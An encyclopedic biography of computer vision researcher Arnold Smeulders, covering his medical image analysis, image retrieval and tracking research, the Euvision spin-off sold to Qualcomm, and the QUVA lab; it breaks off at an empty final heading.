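# Arnold Smeulders: computer vision researcher at the University of Amsterdam

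## From physics at Delft to medical image analysis, 1975 to 1989

Arnold Smeulders (born in The Hague in 1952) is a Dutch computer scientist who has spent most of his career at the University of Amsterdam. He works on computer vision, the study of how computers can extract information from images and video. He became known for his work on content-based image retrieval, which finds pictures by analysing what they show, without relying on text written about them. ACM SIGMM (2017), the multimedia group of a professional society for computer scientists, gave him its award for outstanding technical contributions for this work. In its citation, the group also credited him with a start-up that he sold to the chip maker Qualcomm, and with research programmes that brought together academics and companies across the Netherlands.

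Until 1989 Smeulders worked on medical images, mostly pictures of cells under a microscope.

### Pixels, features and classifiers

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels, each with a number that records its brightness (a colour picture usually needs three numbers per pixel). *Image Processing for Mitoses in Sections of Breast Cancer* (Kaman, Smeulders and colleagues, 1984), a study of breast tissue at Delft, used scans of 256 by 256 pixels with 32 shades of grey. Each scan was therefore a grid of 65,536 numbers. Neighbouring pixels were 0.25 micron apart in the tissue (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), so a cell nucleus 10 microns across would span about 40 pixels.

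A single pixel contains almost no information about whether a cell is healthy, so researchers compute features, which are numbers measured from an image, such as the area or colour of a region. The simplest feature is area. Each pixel in the Delft scans covered 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 square micron, so a nucleus of 1,256 pixels has an area of 78.5 square microns. Other features measure how dark the nucleus is, how rough its outline is, or how its texture varies.

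A classifier is a rule that turns features into a label. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the cell abnormal if the sum is above a threshold and normal if it is below. Researchers derive the weights from examples that experts have already labelled, then test the rule on other examples, because it can fit the examples used to derive it and still fail on new ones.

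In deep learning, which now dominates computer vision, a network with many layers of adjustable weights also learns the features from large numbers of examples. In the 1970s and 1980s people generally had to invent the features themselves, and much of Smeulders's early work consisted of doing this.

### Leiden and the cervical smear

Smeulders earned his degree in applied physics at Delft in 1977. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as a master's and doctoral assistant at Leiden's medical faculty from 1975 to 1981, working on cervical cells under A.R. Bakker and J.S. Ploem. He received his doctorate on 2 March 1983 for his thesis, *Pattern analysis of cervical specimens*.

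Smeulders's doctorate was in medicine, from Leiden, according to the University of Amsterdam's register entry, *prof. dr. ir. A.W.M. Smeulders*. Other records are inconsistent. The list of posts on his Academia Europaea member page, *Arnold Smeulders*, dates the PhD to 1981, but a biography from the same academy gives 1983. A biographical note in van Ginneken, Smeulders and colleagues' *Design of the Diagnostic Encyclopedia Workstation (DEW)* (1990), about a later project, calls it a physics doctorate from Delft. The register entry is probably the most reliable, since it fits both the date of the thesis and his own account of where he worked.

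The thesis belonged to a long effort to automate the Pap smear, the test in which a doctor or nurse scrapes cells from the cervix and a technician looks for early signs of cancer. According to *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* (Bengtsson and Malm, 2014), the technician covers about a thousand fields of view per slide in five to ten minutes. In an abnormal cell the nucleus is larger and less regular, and its chromatin (the material that carries the DNA) looks coarser. Engineers expected a machine to be able to detect these signs because they are easy to describe.

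The machine first has to isolate each nucleus, a step called segmentation. The earliest systems did it with a threshold, treating every pixel darker than some value as part of a nucleus. Next it has to discard whatever is not a usable cell, such as clumps of blood, mucus or overlapping cells. It then measures the features of each remaining nucleus and classifies it. Finally it judges the whole specimen. The simplest version counts the flagged cells and calls the slide suspicious if there are too many. The first such machine, the American Cytoanalyzer, failed in the early 1960s because it could not discard enough debris. So much of the debris resembled large nuclei that every sample, including the healthy ones, looked suspicious.

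An invented example illustrates the arithmetic behind that failure. Suppose a specimen has 50,000 normal cells and 10 abnormal ones, and a classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of the normal cells and catches 8 of the abnormal ones. The machine then reports 58 suspicious cells for this patient, 50 of them false alarms, and about 50 for a healthy patient. If the errors fall at random, the count for healthy patients typically varies by about 7 either way (the square root of 50), so a doctor can learn almost nothing from a count of 58.

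Bengtsson and Malm recommend a classifier that flags fewer than 0.001% of normal cells, even if it misses 80% of the abnormal ones and so finds only 2 to 4 on a slide that holds 10 to 20. On the invented specimen, it would find two abnormal cells and produce an average of 0.5 false alarms. Such a classifier needs well-focused images, clean segmentation and very good features.

Smeulders worked on the features, particularly chromatin texture, which Bengtsson and Malm consider the most important evidence in the nucleus. The most common way to measure texture is statistical, by counting how often a pixel of one grey level lies next to a pixel of another. The resulting numbers may separate the classes, but a pathologist cannot easily connect them with anything visible. Smeulders instead segmented the nucleus itself, beginning with *An image segmentation approach to the analysis of nuclear texture*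 (1978). *Texture analysis of cervical cell nuclei by segmentation of chromatin patterns* (1979) used region growing, which generally starts from a seed pixel and keeps adding neighbours that resemble it, to pick out the patches of dense chromatin. Features computed from those patches correspond to things a person can see in the microscope.

He tested the method on 112 nuclei, scanned from photographic negatives in steps of 0.125 micron. The preliminary result was "promising" for telling negative specimens from positive ones. A trial of that size could show that the features carried useful information, but not that the method would work in screening, where a single smear may hold 100,000 cells or more and nobody has selected suitable cells beforehand.

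Leiden also had a machine for whole specimens, the Leyden Television Analysis System (LEYTAS), which Ploem, van Driel-Kulker and colleagues describe in *Image analysis combined with quantitative cytochemistry* (1986). It found the outlines of nuclei, applied limits on size and darkness, and rejected artefacts. Smeulders worked with the LEYTAS team on recognising the cells that the machine preselected. According to Bengtsson and Malm, the reported accuracy of several systems of that generation was in the range of human screeners, but none reached the market, largely because automated microscopes and fast enough computers cost too much. American regulators approved the first commercial product only in 1998, and allowed it to clear about a quarter of slides without human review.

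Computer-assisted screening eventually caught up with manual reading. Richtlijnendatabase's *Cervixcytologie en hrHPV*, a Dutch medical guideline, gives it a sensitivity of 94% for the most serious precancerous lesions and cancers, against 92.7% for manual reading, and rates the evidence as moderate.

### Counting dividing cells at Delft

From 1981 to 1984 Smeulders worked mostly at the city hospital in Delft and spent the rest of his time in the pattern recognition group of the university's applied physics department. The 1984 breast cancer study comes from this period. Its aim was to count mitoses, or dividing nuclei, because their number helps predict how a tumour will develop. Counting them by eye is tedious, and observers disagree on the count.

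To establish the correct answers, Kaman and colleagues first showed photographs to five experienced pathologists. They accepted a nucleus as dividing only if all five agreed, which gave them 45 dividing nuclei, 1,172 non-dividing nuclei and 68 doubtful cases.

The early steps worked well. A brightness threshold and the removal of small specks eliminated three quarters of the non-dividing nuclei without losing any dividing ones. Limits on area, average brightness and evenness raised the share eliminated to 85%, but also removed 10% of the dividing nuclei. A linear classifier then used features of the outline, but the result was, in the paper's words, "rather disappointing". The fully automatic version missed 37% of the dividing nuclei and let through 5% of the others.

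Those percentages look worse given how rare dividing nuclei are: they make up between 0.1% and 1.5% of the nuclei in ordinary sections of breast cancer. At 1%, a thousand nuclei would include 10 dividing ones, and the program would find about 6 of them, along with some 50 false alarms. This estimate is a little unfair to the method, because the team deliberately chose photographs full of lookalikes, which probably lowered its score. But they also traced many errors to segmentation. Some dividing nuclei barely stood out from their surroundings, and a threshold could not always recover the outline that a person saw.

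They proposed automating only part of the task. The computer would discard the easy cases and gather the remaining candidates in one composite picture, and a pathologist would strike out the wrong ones. Their numbers seem to support this division, because the program was good at narrowing down the candidates but poor at making the final selection.

### The Vrije Universiteit, Rotterdam and Yale

In 1984 Smeulders moved to the Vrije Universiteit (Free University) in Amsterdam, and later to Erasmus University Rotterdam. His CVs differ on the details. According to the most detailed one, from Academia Europaea, he was an assistant professor at the Vrije Universiteit from 1984 to 1987, half in pathology and half in medical informatics, and then an associate professor of medical informatics at Erasmus until 1989. His own chronology lists the same ranks in the same order but gives no year for the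 move, which he says he made because his group moved. The short biographies on both sites list him as an associate professor at both universities, which looks like a simplification.

His publications fit the longer version. *Quantification of Epithelial Volume by Image Processing Applied to Ovarian Tumors* (Schipper, Smeulders and Baak, 1987), accepted in January of that year, lists his address as medical informatics at the Free University. He also worked on blood cells in these years, publishing *Automated White Blood Cell Classification Revisited* (1987) with Bao, den Harink and Gelsema.

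In 1987 Smeulders went to Yale on a Fulbright grant as a visiting associate professor. In 1989 Carl Jaffe, Pat Lynch and Smeulders published *Hypermedia techniques for diagnostic imaging instruction*, on a videodisc encyclopedia of echocardiography, the ultrasound imaging of the heart. Jaffe and Lynch had been developing computer-aided medical teaching together at Yale since 1985, according to the Yale Center for Advanced Instructional Media. Judging by the names and dates, the paper probably grew out of Smeulders's visit.

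### The Diagnostic Encyclopedia Workstation

A similar idea, applied to ovarian tumours, became the best-known product of his medical years. ACM SIGMM credits Smeulders with introducing the Diagnostic Encyclopedia Workstation in 1989. A team at two universities built it over several years. Ingrid Brooymans programmed the user interface at the Free University between 1986 and 1988. The pathologist W. Jansen spent three years in the pathology department there on the text and pictures, and Jan Baak, a professor of pathology at the same university, also collaborated. Astrid van Ginneken, a physician in the medical informatics department at Erasmus, made the system the subject of her doctorate, *Interactive consultation and formalization of knowledge* (van Ginneken, 1989), with Smeulders and Jan van Bemmel as supervisors. *Construction of the Diagnostic Encyclopedia Workstation*, a paper by Jansen,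 van Ginneken and colleagues, appeared in the same year as her thesis.

The workstation was a reference work for pathologists examining a difficult slide, who would otherwise have consulted several books, most of them with one or two black-and-white photographs per disease. It did not analyse images or propose diagnoses. It ran on an IBM personal computer with a 30-megabyte disk. The pictures were stored on a videodisc, which could hold 54,000 images per side, and appeared on a separate monitor. By 1990, van Ginneken and colleagues had entered 85 diagnoses and 158 patient cases, with about 3,000 pictures.

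The team organised the medical knowledge around the World Health Organization's classification of ovarian tumours, a tree that runs from the organ through groups and subgroups to single diagnoses. Each diagnosis had text under fixed headings such as clinical signs, microscopy and prognosis, along with links to cases, literature and the diseases most easily mistaken for it. Because one case could illustrate several diagnoses, a strict tree would have required storing the same material many times. The team instead chose a relational database, which stores each item once, in a table, and records the connections separately. ACM SIGMM's citation likens the result to a "handcrafted ontology", a map of concepts and their relations drawn up by hand.

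A pathologist who suspected a granulosa cell tumour would click down the tree to that diagnosis and read the microscopic description. Small squares in the text called up pictures of the features described. If the slide might instead show a carcinoid, another kind of tumour, a table listed the similarities and differences between the two, and one more click switched to the carcinoid.

The team then compared the system with books. In *Evaluation of a Diagnostic Encyclopedia Workstation for Ovarian Pathology*, van Ginneken, Baak and colleagues (1990) gave 12 pathologists, from beginners to experts, two sets of 13 cases. Half used three standard textbooks for the first set and the workstation for the second, and the other half did the reverse. The pathologists were more accurate with the books, whether the team measured closeness to the reference diagnosis by the official classification or by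 appearance. The team found no significant difference in the clinical consequences of the errors, in agreement among the pathologists or in the time they took.

van Ginneken and colleagues argued that the test was biased against their system, and they had a point. Most cases came with a single stained slide, so the pathologists could make little use of pictures in other stains, and many of the best-documented cases were already on the videodisc and therefore unavailable as test material. Nobody in the group had experience with computers, yet all of them could work the system after about 20 minutes, and most thought it very valuable for training.

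According to the log files, the pathologists made 56 wrong diagnoses while using the workstation, and in 38 of them they had never opened the page of the correct disease. The tree helped people who already had roughly the right diagnosis in mind. Several times a pathologist clicked through one picture after another, hoping for one that resembled the slide under the microscope, and sometimes gave up long before reaching the end. The team had indexed every picture by diagnosis, case, stain and magnification, but the computer could not search by what a picture looked like.

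## Image search and object recognition at the University of Amsterdam, from 1989

In 1989 Smeulders moved to the University of Amsterdam and at first worked in two faculties. Academia Europaea lists him as a part-time full professor of biological information processing and a part-time associate professor of computer science. According to the university's register, he took up a full chair in information systems, with an emphasis on multimedia, on 1 January 1994 and held the biology chair until July 1995. He gave his inaugural lecture, "Taal en teken" ("Language and sign"), on 23 May 1996. He remained interested in the connection between words and pictures, and Smeulders (2014), in *Homepage of Arnold Smeulders*, asked how words can be learned for the contents of an image.

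His research group, Intelligent Sensory Information Systems (ISIS), studied computer vision, machines that learn from images, and the meaning of pictures. According to *What I did*, his own University of Amsterdam list of posts, he directed the Informatics Institute from 1996 to 2001 and the Intelligent Systems Lab Amsterdam, the larger laboratory around ISIS, from 2004 to 2009. In 2018 the university appointed Cees Snoek, who had worked there since 2001, to the chair of Intelligent Sensory Information Systems.

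Doctoral students did much of the group's research. Academia Europaea's biography, last edited in October 2013, mentions 60 of them. In 2017 ACM SIGMM counted 45 graduates on the broad topic of image retrieval. The larger figure may include students who worked on other subjects or had not yet finished. In 2017 about twenty former students were still active in science, five of them as full professors.

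### Searching with a picture

After the Diagnostic Encyclopedia Workstation, Smeulders turned to searching for images by their appearance. According to ACM SIGMM, he launched one of the first image search engines in 1991, which indexed images automatically and let users search interactively.

Engines of this kind generally compute a list of features for every picture in advance. When the user supplies an example picture, the program computes the same features for it and returns the pictures with the closest numbers. A popular feature was the colour histogram, which divides the possible colours into, say, 64 bins and counts the pixels in each. A red car produces nearly the same counts on the left of a photograph as on the right. But the histogram doesn't record where the colours are, and in large collections too many unrelated pictures have similar counts. In experiments, the limit for 64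 bins was a collection of about 25,000 images.

*Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (2000) reviewed 200 references and traced the field's difficulties to two gaps. Smeulders wrote it with Marcel Worring, who was also at ISIS, and with Simone Santini, Amarnath Gupta and Ramesh Jain, who worked in San Diego.

The sensory gap is the difference between an object in the world and the information a computer can derive from a recording of it. The same car looks different at noon and at dusk, or with a tree in front of it, and two different objects can produce identical pictures. The semantic gap is the mismatch between what a program can extract from visual data and what those data mean to a particular user in a particular situation. A program may be able to find sunsets by searching for a large orange disc near the centre of the picture, but lamps come in too many designs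 for a similar shortcut to work.

The size of the semantic gap depends on the collection. In a narrow domain, such as frontal photographs of faces against a plain background, appearance varies in limited and predictable ways, so a designer can build in knowledge of the subject. The internet is the broadest domain, where the same meaning can take any number of visual forms. The cervical smears Smeulders had studied were difficult to analyze even though they belonged to a much narrower domain.

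The review blamed most of the disappointment with early systems on designers who had overlooked the semantic gap. Its main argument was that a search engine does not have to understand a picture completely. It may be enough to return pictures that are similar in the sense the user intends, which the user can convey by giving examples and reacting to the results. The engine uses this input to narrow a broad domain to the part the user cares about.

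This works better for some searches than for others. A user looking for a specific picture, or for any picture of a given class, can recognise a correct result. A user who is browsing starts without a definite aim, and the authors thought the semantic gap hampered browsing most.

They also considered machine learning "inevitable" for bringing meaning to the user, and expected it to succeed first with large labelled collections in narrow domains. They saw possibilities in learning from captions too, and were largely right on both points.

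ACM SIGMM calls the review the most cited paper of its discipline. Its vocabulary spread, but progress on image retrieval was slower. In *The Holy Grail of Multimedia Information Retrieval*, a critique written in 2008 or later, Theo Pavlidis collected other researchers' judgments that image retrieval was still unsatisfactory. One judgment was that it was not significantly used in routine clinical medicine, the field Smeulders had come from.

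### Invariance

ISIS worked on the sensory gap mainly through invariance, the property of a measurement that stays the same when an irrelevant condition changes. Suppose a camera records a matte brown surface as (120, 60, 20), the amounts of red, green and blue. If the light halves, the same surface becomes (60, 30, 10), and a program that compares the raw values sees two different colours. But if it divides each value by the sum of all three, it gets the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 both times:

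r = R / (R + G + B), and likewise for green and blue.

Shiny surfaces need something else. Under white light, a highlight adds roughly the same amount to all three channels. If it adds 40, the brown becomes (160, 100, 60), and the proportions shift to about 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. Theo Gevers and Smeulders derived a measure for this case from a physical model of reflection. It uses the differences between the channels:

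|R − G| / (|R − G| + |B − R| + |G − B|)

For the original brown this gives 60 / (60 + 100 + 40) = 0.3. The highlight leaves every difference unchanged, so the result is still 0.3. Halving the light halves every difference, so the ratio is again 0.3.

Neither measure corrects for a change in the colour of the light. To do this, Gevers and Smeulders compared neighbouring points. They multiplied the red value of the first point by the green value of the second, then divided the result by the red value of the second times the green value of the first. If a lamp doubles the red everywhere, the factor of two appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

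Invariance also removes real differences. Black, grey and white all have the proportions ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, so a program that relied on proportions alone could not distinguish the squares of a chessboard. The second formula fails on greys because it divides zero by zero. Smeulders and colleagues therefore advised choosing the tightest set of invariants that covers the expected changes. They also complained that hardly anyone had measured how well invariant features still distinguished objects. Jan-Mark Geusebroek, Smeulders and Rein van den Boomgaard did some of the first work on this in 2000. The group's best-known papers on invariance are *PicToSeek* (2000), which combined colour and shape invariants in a search engine, and *Color Invariance* (2001).

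### Detecting 101 concepts in television news

The 2000 review ended with a call for shared test collections, because researchers had almost never compared their methods under the same conditions. For video, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) met this need with TRECVID, its yearly video-search evaluation. But TRECVID scored only a system's final output, so if one team beat another, nobody could tell whether it had better features, a better classifier or better use of the soundtrack.

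In *The Challenge Problem for Automated Detection of 101 Semantic Concepts in Multimedia*, Snoek, Worring and colleagues (2006) tried to make the intermediate steps in detecting concepts comparable. They used 85 hours of Arabic, Chinese and American television news, divided into camera shots, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. One person completed the labels for 101 concepts, from "people" and "sky" to "Tony Blair", each with at least 30 examples. The team released the labels with its features, trained classifiers and results so that others could replace one component and keep the rest.

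For the visual features, a program compared regions of a representative frame with 15 simple categories such as road, sky and water, using eight arrangements of regions. This gave 15 × 8 = 120 numbers per frame. An object's surroundings therefore counted as evidence. Smeulders later wrote on his homepage that boats are best described as "a hole in the water". The text features came from automatic speech recognition and, for the foreign broadcasts, machine translation, both of which made many errors.

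The program ranked all the test shots for each concept, and the team scored each ranking by average precision. To calculate it, they found the share of correct shots among the results down to and including each correct one, then averaged those shares. If two shots are correct and the program ranks them first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. Early fusion uses a single classifier for the visual and text features together, while late fusion uses a separate classifier for each and another to combine their outputs.

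| Experiment | Mean average precision | Concepts on which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Visual features only | 0.216 | 45 |
| Text only | 0.147 | 14 |
| Early fusion | 0.201 | 28 |
| Late fusion | 0.191 | 14 |
| Method chosen per concept on the training data | 0.237 | – |

No method was best for every concept. Text worked much better than the visual features for weather reports (0.730 against 0.405), probably because forecasters use a small and distinctive vocabulary. For soccer, the visual features scored 0.503 and text scored zero, and early fusion lowered the result to 0.079. The last method was supposed to pick the best of the other four, but did so for only 50 of the 101 concepts.

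"People" scored 0.831 with visual features, but people appear in 76% of the test shots, so a random ranking would score about 0.76. The soccer result is far more impressive because soccer appears in only 0.29% of the shots. Cycling scored 0.950 from text alone, but Snoek and colleagues found that the shots came from commercials, so the program was largely recognising repeats. Boats scored only 0.096 with visual features.

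The group used the challenge to test its own systems. *The MediaMill TRECVID 2006 Semantic Video Search Engine* (2006) describes its entries that year for concept detection and search. According to Academia Europaea's biography, the ISIS search engine ranked in the top three at TRECVID every year from 2006 to 2013. ACM SIGMM credits Smeulders's students with winning several editions of the concept detection and interactive search tasks. Neither account comes from NIST, which runs TRECVID.

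Deep networks later replaced both the hand-designed features and the fixed lexicon. Models such as OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learn from hundreds of millions of pictures paired with text, and can match a picture to a phrase that isn't on a predefined list of concepts.

### Selective search

Detecting that a shot contains a car is easier than locating the car within it. A picture of 500 by 375 pixels contains almost nine billion possible rectangles. Around 2010 the leading detectors checked only a coarse grid of positions and a few fixed shapes, but this still left so many candidates that they were limited to simple features and a fast classifier.

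An older approach segmented the picture first and then identified the segments. Smeulders's early work on cell nuclei had depended on this approach, but it is hard to apply to ordinary photographs. A person's face and sweater have little in common visually, so a program has no basis for grouping them until it has identified the person.

van de Sande, Uijlings and colleagues, in *Segmentation as Selective Search for Object Recognition* (2011), proposed a compromise: use segmentation to generate many approximate locations, because a detector can reject a bad candidate later but cannot recover an object that it never considered. Uijlings, van de Sande and colleagues (2013), in *Selective Search for Object Recognition*, give the full method:

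1. A fast algorithm divides the picture into small regions, ideally without any region spanning two objects.
2. The program computes how similar each region is to each of its neighbours.
3. It merges the most similar pair and computes the similarity of the new region to its neighbours.
4. It repeats this until the whole picture is one region.
5. It draws a box around every region that existed at any stage, and removes duplicates.

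Starting from 200 regions, the program makes 199 merges and ends up with 399 regions in total, ranging in size from a button to the whole scene.

The similarity score is the sum of four measures. For colour, the program adds up the smaller value in each bin of two histograms. With three bins, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) would score 0.25 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.75. It compares texture in the same way. The third measure favours small regions, which prevents one large region from absorbing its neighbours one by one. The fourth favours regions that fit into each other, as a wheel fits into a car.

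No single combination of settings works for every picture, so the team ran the procedure many times with different ones. They applied the earlier work on invariance by using colour values that change with the light in some runs and values that do not in others, which helped to isolate a car in a dark photograph. The most thorough version combined five colour representations, four sets of similarity measures and four starting segmentations, for a total of 80 runs.

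The team tested the boxes on Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs with 20 classes of object. They counted an object as found if the area shared by one of their boxes and the box marking the object was more than half the total area the two covered. The fast version found 98.0% of the objects with 2,134 boxes per picture, in about 4 seconds. The thorough version found 99.1% with 10,097 boxes, in about 17 seconds. An exhaustive search with about 100,000 boxes for each class found 93.3%.

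With fewer boxes to check, Uijlings and colleagues could use a classifier that needed more computation per box. They used a "bag of words", which matches each small patch of the picture to one of 4,000 typical patches and counts how often each typical patch occurs. They did this for three types of patch description and for 30 subdivisions of the box, which makes 4,000 × 3 × 30 = 360,000 numbers per box. On the 2010 Pascal test the system had the best score for 9 of the 20 classes, mostly animals and other things that change shape. Other systems did better on most rigid objects, such as buses and bottles. In the detection task of the 2011 ImageNet contest, with 1,000 classes, it had an error rate of 42.5%, against 56.5% for an entry from the University of Tokyo.

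In one experiment, adding the correct boxes to the thorough version's proposals raised average precision only from 0.360 to 0.377. The boxes were already good enough, so any large improvement would have to come from better features.

R-CNN, which Ross Girshick and colleagues published in 2014, applied a deep network to about 2,000 selective-search boxes per picture and greatly improved on earlier detectors. In 2015 Faster R-CNN replaced selective search with a small network that proposes boxes from features the detector has already computed, and many later detectors have no separate proposal step.

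### Nineteen trackers on 315 videos

Tracking means following an object through a video, given a box around it in the first frame. Papers typically tested a new method on five to ten videos, too few to cover changes of light, obstructions, camera shake and other difficulties. Smeulders, Chu and colleagues (2013) ran 19 trackers on 315 videos for *Visual Tracking*, a survey that appeared in print in 2014. Dung Chu contributed equally with Smeulders, and the other authors came from universities in Modena and Florida.

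Most of the videos came from YouTube, and the targets included faces, an octopus, a plastic bag and a completely transparent glass. The clips averaged 9.2 seconds, apart from ten that lasted one to two minutes. Two laboratories ran every tracker to check that the results did not depend on the machine. Getting a single tracker to work took between a day and a month.

A tracker succeeded in a frame if its box overlapped the correct one by at least half. The team combined precision P (the share of the tracker's boxes that were right) and recall R (the share of the target's appearances that the tracker found) into one score per video, F = 2PR / (P + R). They then sorted each tracker's scores into a survival curve, which in medicine shows how many patients are still alive after a given time.

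The best tracker, STR, averaged 0.66, followed by FBT (0.64), TST (0.62), TLD (0.61) and L1O (0.60). These five did significantly better than the rest but had no method in common. FBT learns to tell the target from its background and builds on a 2006 method from Smeulders's own group. TLD combines a tracker with a detector.

The result for NCC was even more surprising. NCC simply searches for the patch most similar to the target in the first frame and never updates its model of the target, yet it scored 0.57 and tied for sixth place, ahead of many programs that were more elaborate. Smeulders and colleagues pointed out that a tracker that keeps updating can learn errors, for example by mistaking part of the background for the target. The short clips probably helped NCC, since a target has less time to change in nine seconds than in ten minutes.

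Other researchers reused the videos. Kristan's presentation *VOT2014 results* lists them among the sources of candidate videos for a yearly tracking contest. The ranking soon became obsolete as deep networks took over. One influential design was the Siamese tracker, which passes the original target and each possible match through the same network and picks the match with the most similar output. This is much like NCC, but with a learned measure of similarity instead of a pixel comparison. The group contributed *Siamese Instance Search for Tracking* in 2016 and took up longer videos in *Tracking for Half an Hour* (2017) and *Long-Term Tracking in the Wild* (2018).

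### Scale in deep networks

Deep learning changed how the group worked on invariance. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so if an object moves to the right, the network's response to it does too. Mathematicians call this equivariance, meaning that the output changes predictably with the input, whereas an invariant output does not change at all. Equivariance preserves more information, including the object's position, which later layers can still use.

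When a car drives towards the camera, its image grows, and filters in an ordinary convolutional network that responded to the small image may not respond to the large one. The network can learn to recognise both, but it needs examples of both. A scale-equivariant network is built so that enlarging the picture changes its responses in a known way. One way to build one is to make each filter from fixed mathematical functions, which a program can stretch to any size without changing the learned weights.

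Ivan Sosnovik, Michał Szmaja and Smeulders published *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* in 2020. Sosnovik, Artem Moskalev and Smeulders applied the idea to tracking in *Scale Equivariance Improves Siamese Tracking* (2021). It suits tracking because targets change size in the image as they approach and recede. The three worked with Anna Sepliarskaia on *LieGG* (2022), which studies the symmetries that networks learn by themselves.

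Another bibliography, *Arnold W. M. Smeulders*, includes at least 270 papers from 1982 to 2023. The newest papers in both lists, from 2023, are *Learning to Summarize Videos by Contrasting Clips* and *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*. The second, by Moskalev, Sepliarskaia, Erik Bekkers and Smeulders, compares the invariance a network learns from examples with the kind its designers build in.

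## Euvision, its sale to Qualcomm, and the company-funded laboratory

The software that ISIS built for TRECVID became the basis of the company Euvision Technologies. Smeulders told Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, that the software had improved every year and that the group had kept its high ranking even after IBM and Microsoft entered the competition.

According to Smeulders, Harro Stokman, then a doctoral student at the Informatics Institute with some business experience, built Euvision around the software with Jan-Willem Klerkx. Stokman was chief executive and Klerkx was commercial director. Smeulders and Snoek had led the research behind the product. *Seeing through machines' eyes*, published by the city's marketing organisation, I amsterdam, calls Smeulders a co-founder, and Amsterdam Data Science's *Interview with Arnold Smeulders, professor of Multimedia Information Analysis* calls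 Euvision "his spin-off company". According to his CV, Snoek joined as head of research and development in July 2011 and stayed until the sale, while also working at the university.

The university's holding company, UvA Holding, had a stake in Euvision from the first year. Stokman told Kaptur, a site about photography and technology, that Euvision was profitable and that its only funding had been seed capital from its own management. UvA Holding's stake would be consistent with this account if it received its shares for something other than cash, such as rights to the software.

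Computable puts the founding five years before the 2014 sale, and Qualcomm's lawyers also dated the spin-off to 2009. The company itself gave 2010.

### Impala

Euvision's software calculated probabilities for each picture, such as a 99% chance that it showed a cat and a 1% chance that it was taken outdoors. To add a category like sunsets or Nike trainers, the company trained the software on example pictures, much as the group had trained its detectors for television news.

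The program's categories depended only on its training, so it could serve very different clients. Dating sites and social networks used it to check profile pictures, and police forces used it to search for images of child abuse. Another client was developing a product to choose pictures for photo books.

Impala, a free app that demonstrated the technology, scanned the pictures on a phone and sorted them into folders such as "Food" and "Sunsets and sunrises", according to PhoneArena's *Impala uses sophisticated algorithms to sort your photos into various categories*. The University of Amsterdam calls it the world's first app to organise smartphone photos automatically.

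The Android version added a camera that classified the scene before the user took a picture, according to Euvision Technologies' press release *Artificial Intelligence on Mobile Phone Makes Us Look Forever Young* (2014). For a bowl of blueberries, for example, the app applied a filter that improved the colours of food. Users could also have the app block any picture of a hand, which demonstrated how phones could be prevented from recording things such as classified military objects.

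All of this ran on the phone, which was difficult in 2014. Euvision used a Qualcomm software library, MARE, to spread the work over several processor cores, and Stokman told Kaptur that phones' computing power was still the main limitation. Qualcomm makes the processors for many phones, so it had an obvious interest in an app that needed faster processors. Euvision had also been a winner of the QPrize, Qualcomm's annual competition, according to socalTECH's *Qualcomm Acquires Euvision* (2014).

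### The sale

Qualcomm bought Euvision in September 2014 and did not disclose the price. The blog Image Sensors World, in *Qualcomm Acquires Dutch Vision Software Startup* (2014), repeated a rumour from the news site Startup Juncture that the price was "in the range of tens of millions of euros". Nobody involved appears to have confirmed this.

A partner at DLA Piper, the law firm that advised Qualcomm, called the deal "challenging and complex" in Legal Monitor's *DLA Piper advises Qualcomm Incorporated on the acquisition of Euvision Technologies* (2014). He said this was because the intellectual property needed protection and Euvision worked closely with a university that was partly a government body.

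Smeulders told Computable that the university had followed Stanford and Oxford, which had been creating spin-offs this way for years, and that this had been decisive for Euvision's success. The approach may explain why Euvision existed for Qualcomm to buy, but Qualcomm presumably had other reasons for choosing it, including the company's TRECVID results and an app that already ran on its software.

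After the sale, Snoek became a principal engineer at Qualcomm and kept his post as associate professor. In 2015 he and Stokman co-authored a TRECVID entry under the names of both Qualcomm Research and the University of Amsterdam.

### QUVA

The sale led to talks about joint research, and on 15 September 2015 Qualcomm and the university opened the QUVA Lab. The agreement was for five years and provided for 15 to 20 researchers, Computable reported. The lab belonged to the university's Informatics Institute, and Qualcomm had an office nearby. Its directors were Smeulders, Snoek and Max Welling, a professor of machine learning. (Qualcomm later gave 2016 as the year of the launch, which is probably a mistake.)

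The only public figure for the funding comes from an interview with Smeulders in the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. Amsterdam Data Science's *Big Data Amsterdam* quotes the interview's headline, "Qualcomm gives our research lab 1 million per year", without a currency. If the amount was in euros, it came to between €50,000 and €67,000 a year for each of 15 to 20 researchers. A doctoral student at the lab earned about €33,000 to €43,000 in 2020, including holiday pay and bonus but not the employer's other costs. The money would therefore have covered most of the salaries, but probably not much equipment.

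By late 2018 the lab had 13 doctoral students and postdocs and more than 25 publications, according to Qualcomm's *How QUVA lab rose to become a center of excellence* (2018). Some of the work had fairly direct uses in phones. One project, BOCK, searched for good settings for a system whose inner workings are unknown, using the results of each trial to choose what to try next. Qualcomm's example was finding the version of a neural network with the best combination of accuracy, speed and battery life on a particular chip.

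In *QUVA Lab looks to the past and to the future* (University of Amsterdam, 2020), Snoek credited the lab with inventing deep Siamese networks for tracking, which he said had become standard worldwide. That is a little generous, since a group at Oxford published a similar and very influential tracker in 2016, the same year as the lab's.

Qualcomm renewed the funding in 2020 for another five years. The university then advertised seven doctoral positions and listed Snoek, Welling and the lab's scientific manager, Efstratios Gavves, as supervisors. It did not list Smeulders, who was 68 that year, although Qualcomm still named him as one of the lab's leaders.

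The second term should have ended in 2025, and it is unclear whether Qualcomm has agreed to a third. Snoek still describes himself as a director of QUVA. His research group, the Video & Image Sense Lab, also lists QUVA on a page with news up to October 2026, but the same page lists another company lab that, according to his CV, ended in 2024. The *QUVA Lab* page of ICAI, the Dutch network of such laboratories, lists current themes but no publications after 2024. The lab probably still exists, perhaps on a smaller scale. Qualcomm certainly remained involved in Amsterdam, since in November 2025 the University of Amsterdam described it as the key industry partner of the local ELLIS unit, part of a European network of AI researchers.

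### Who chose the research and who owned it

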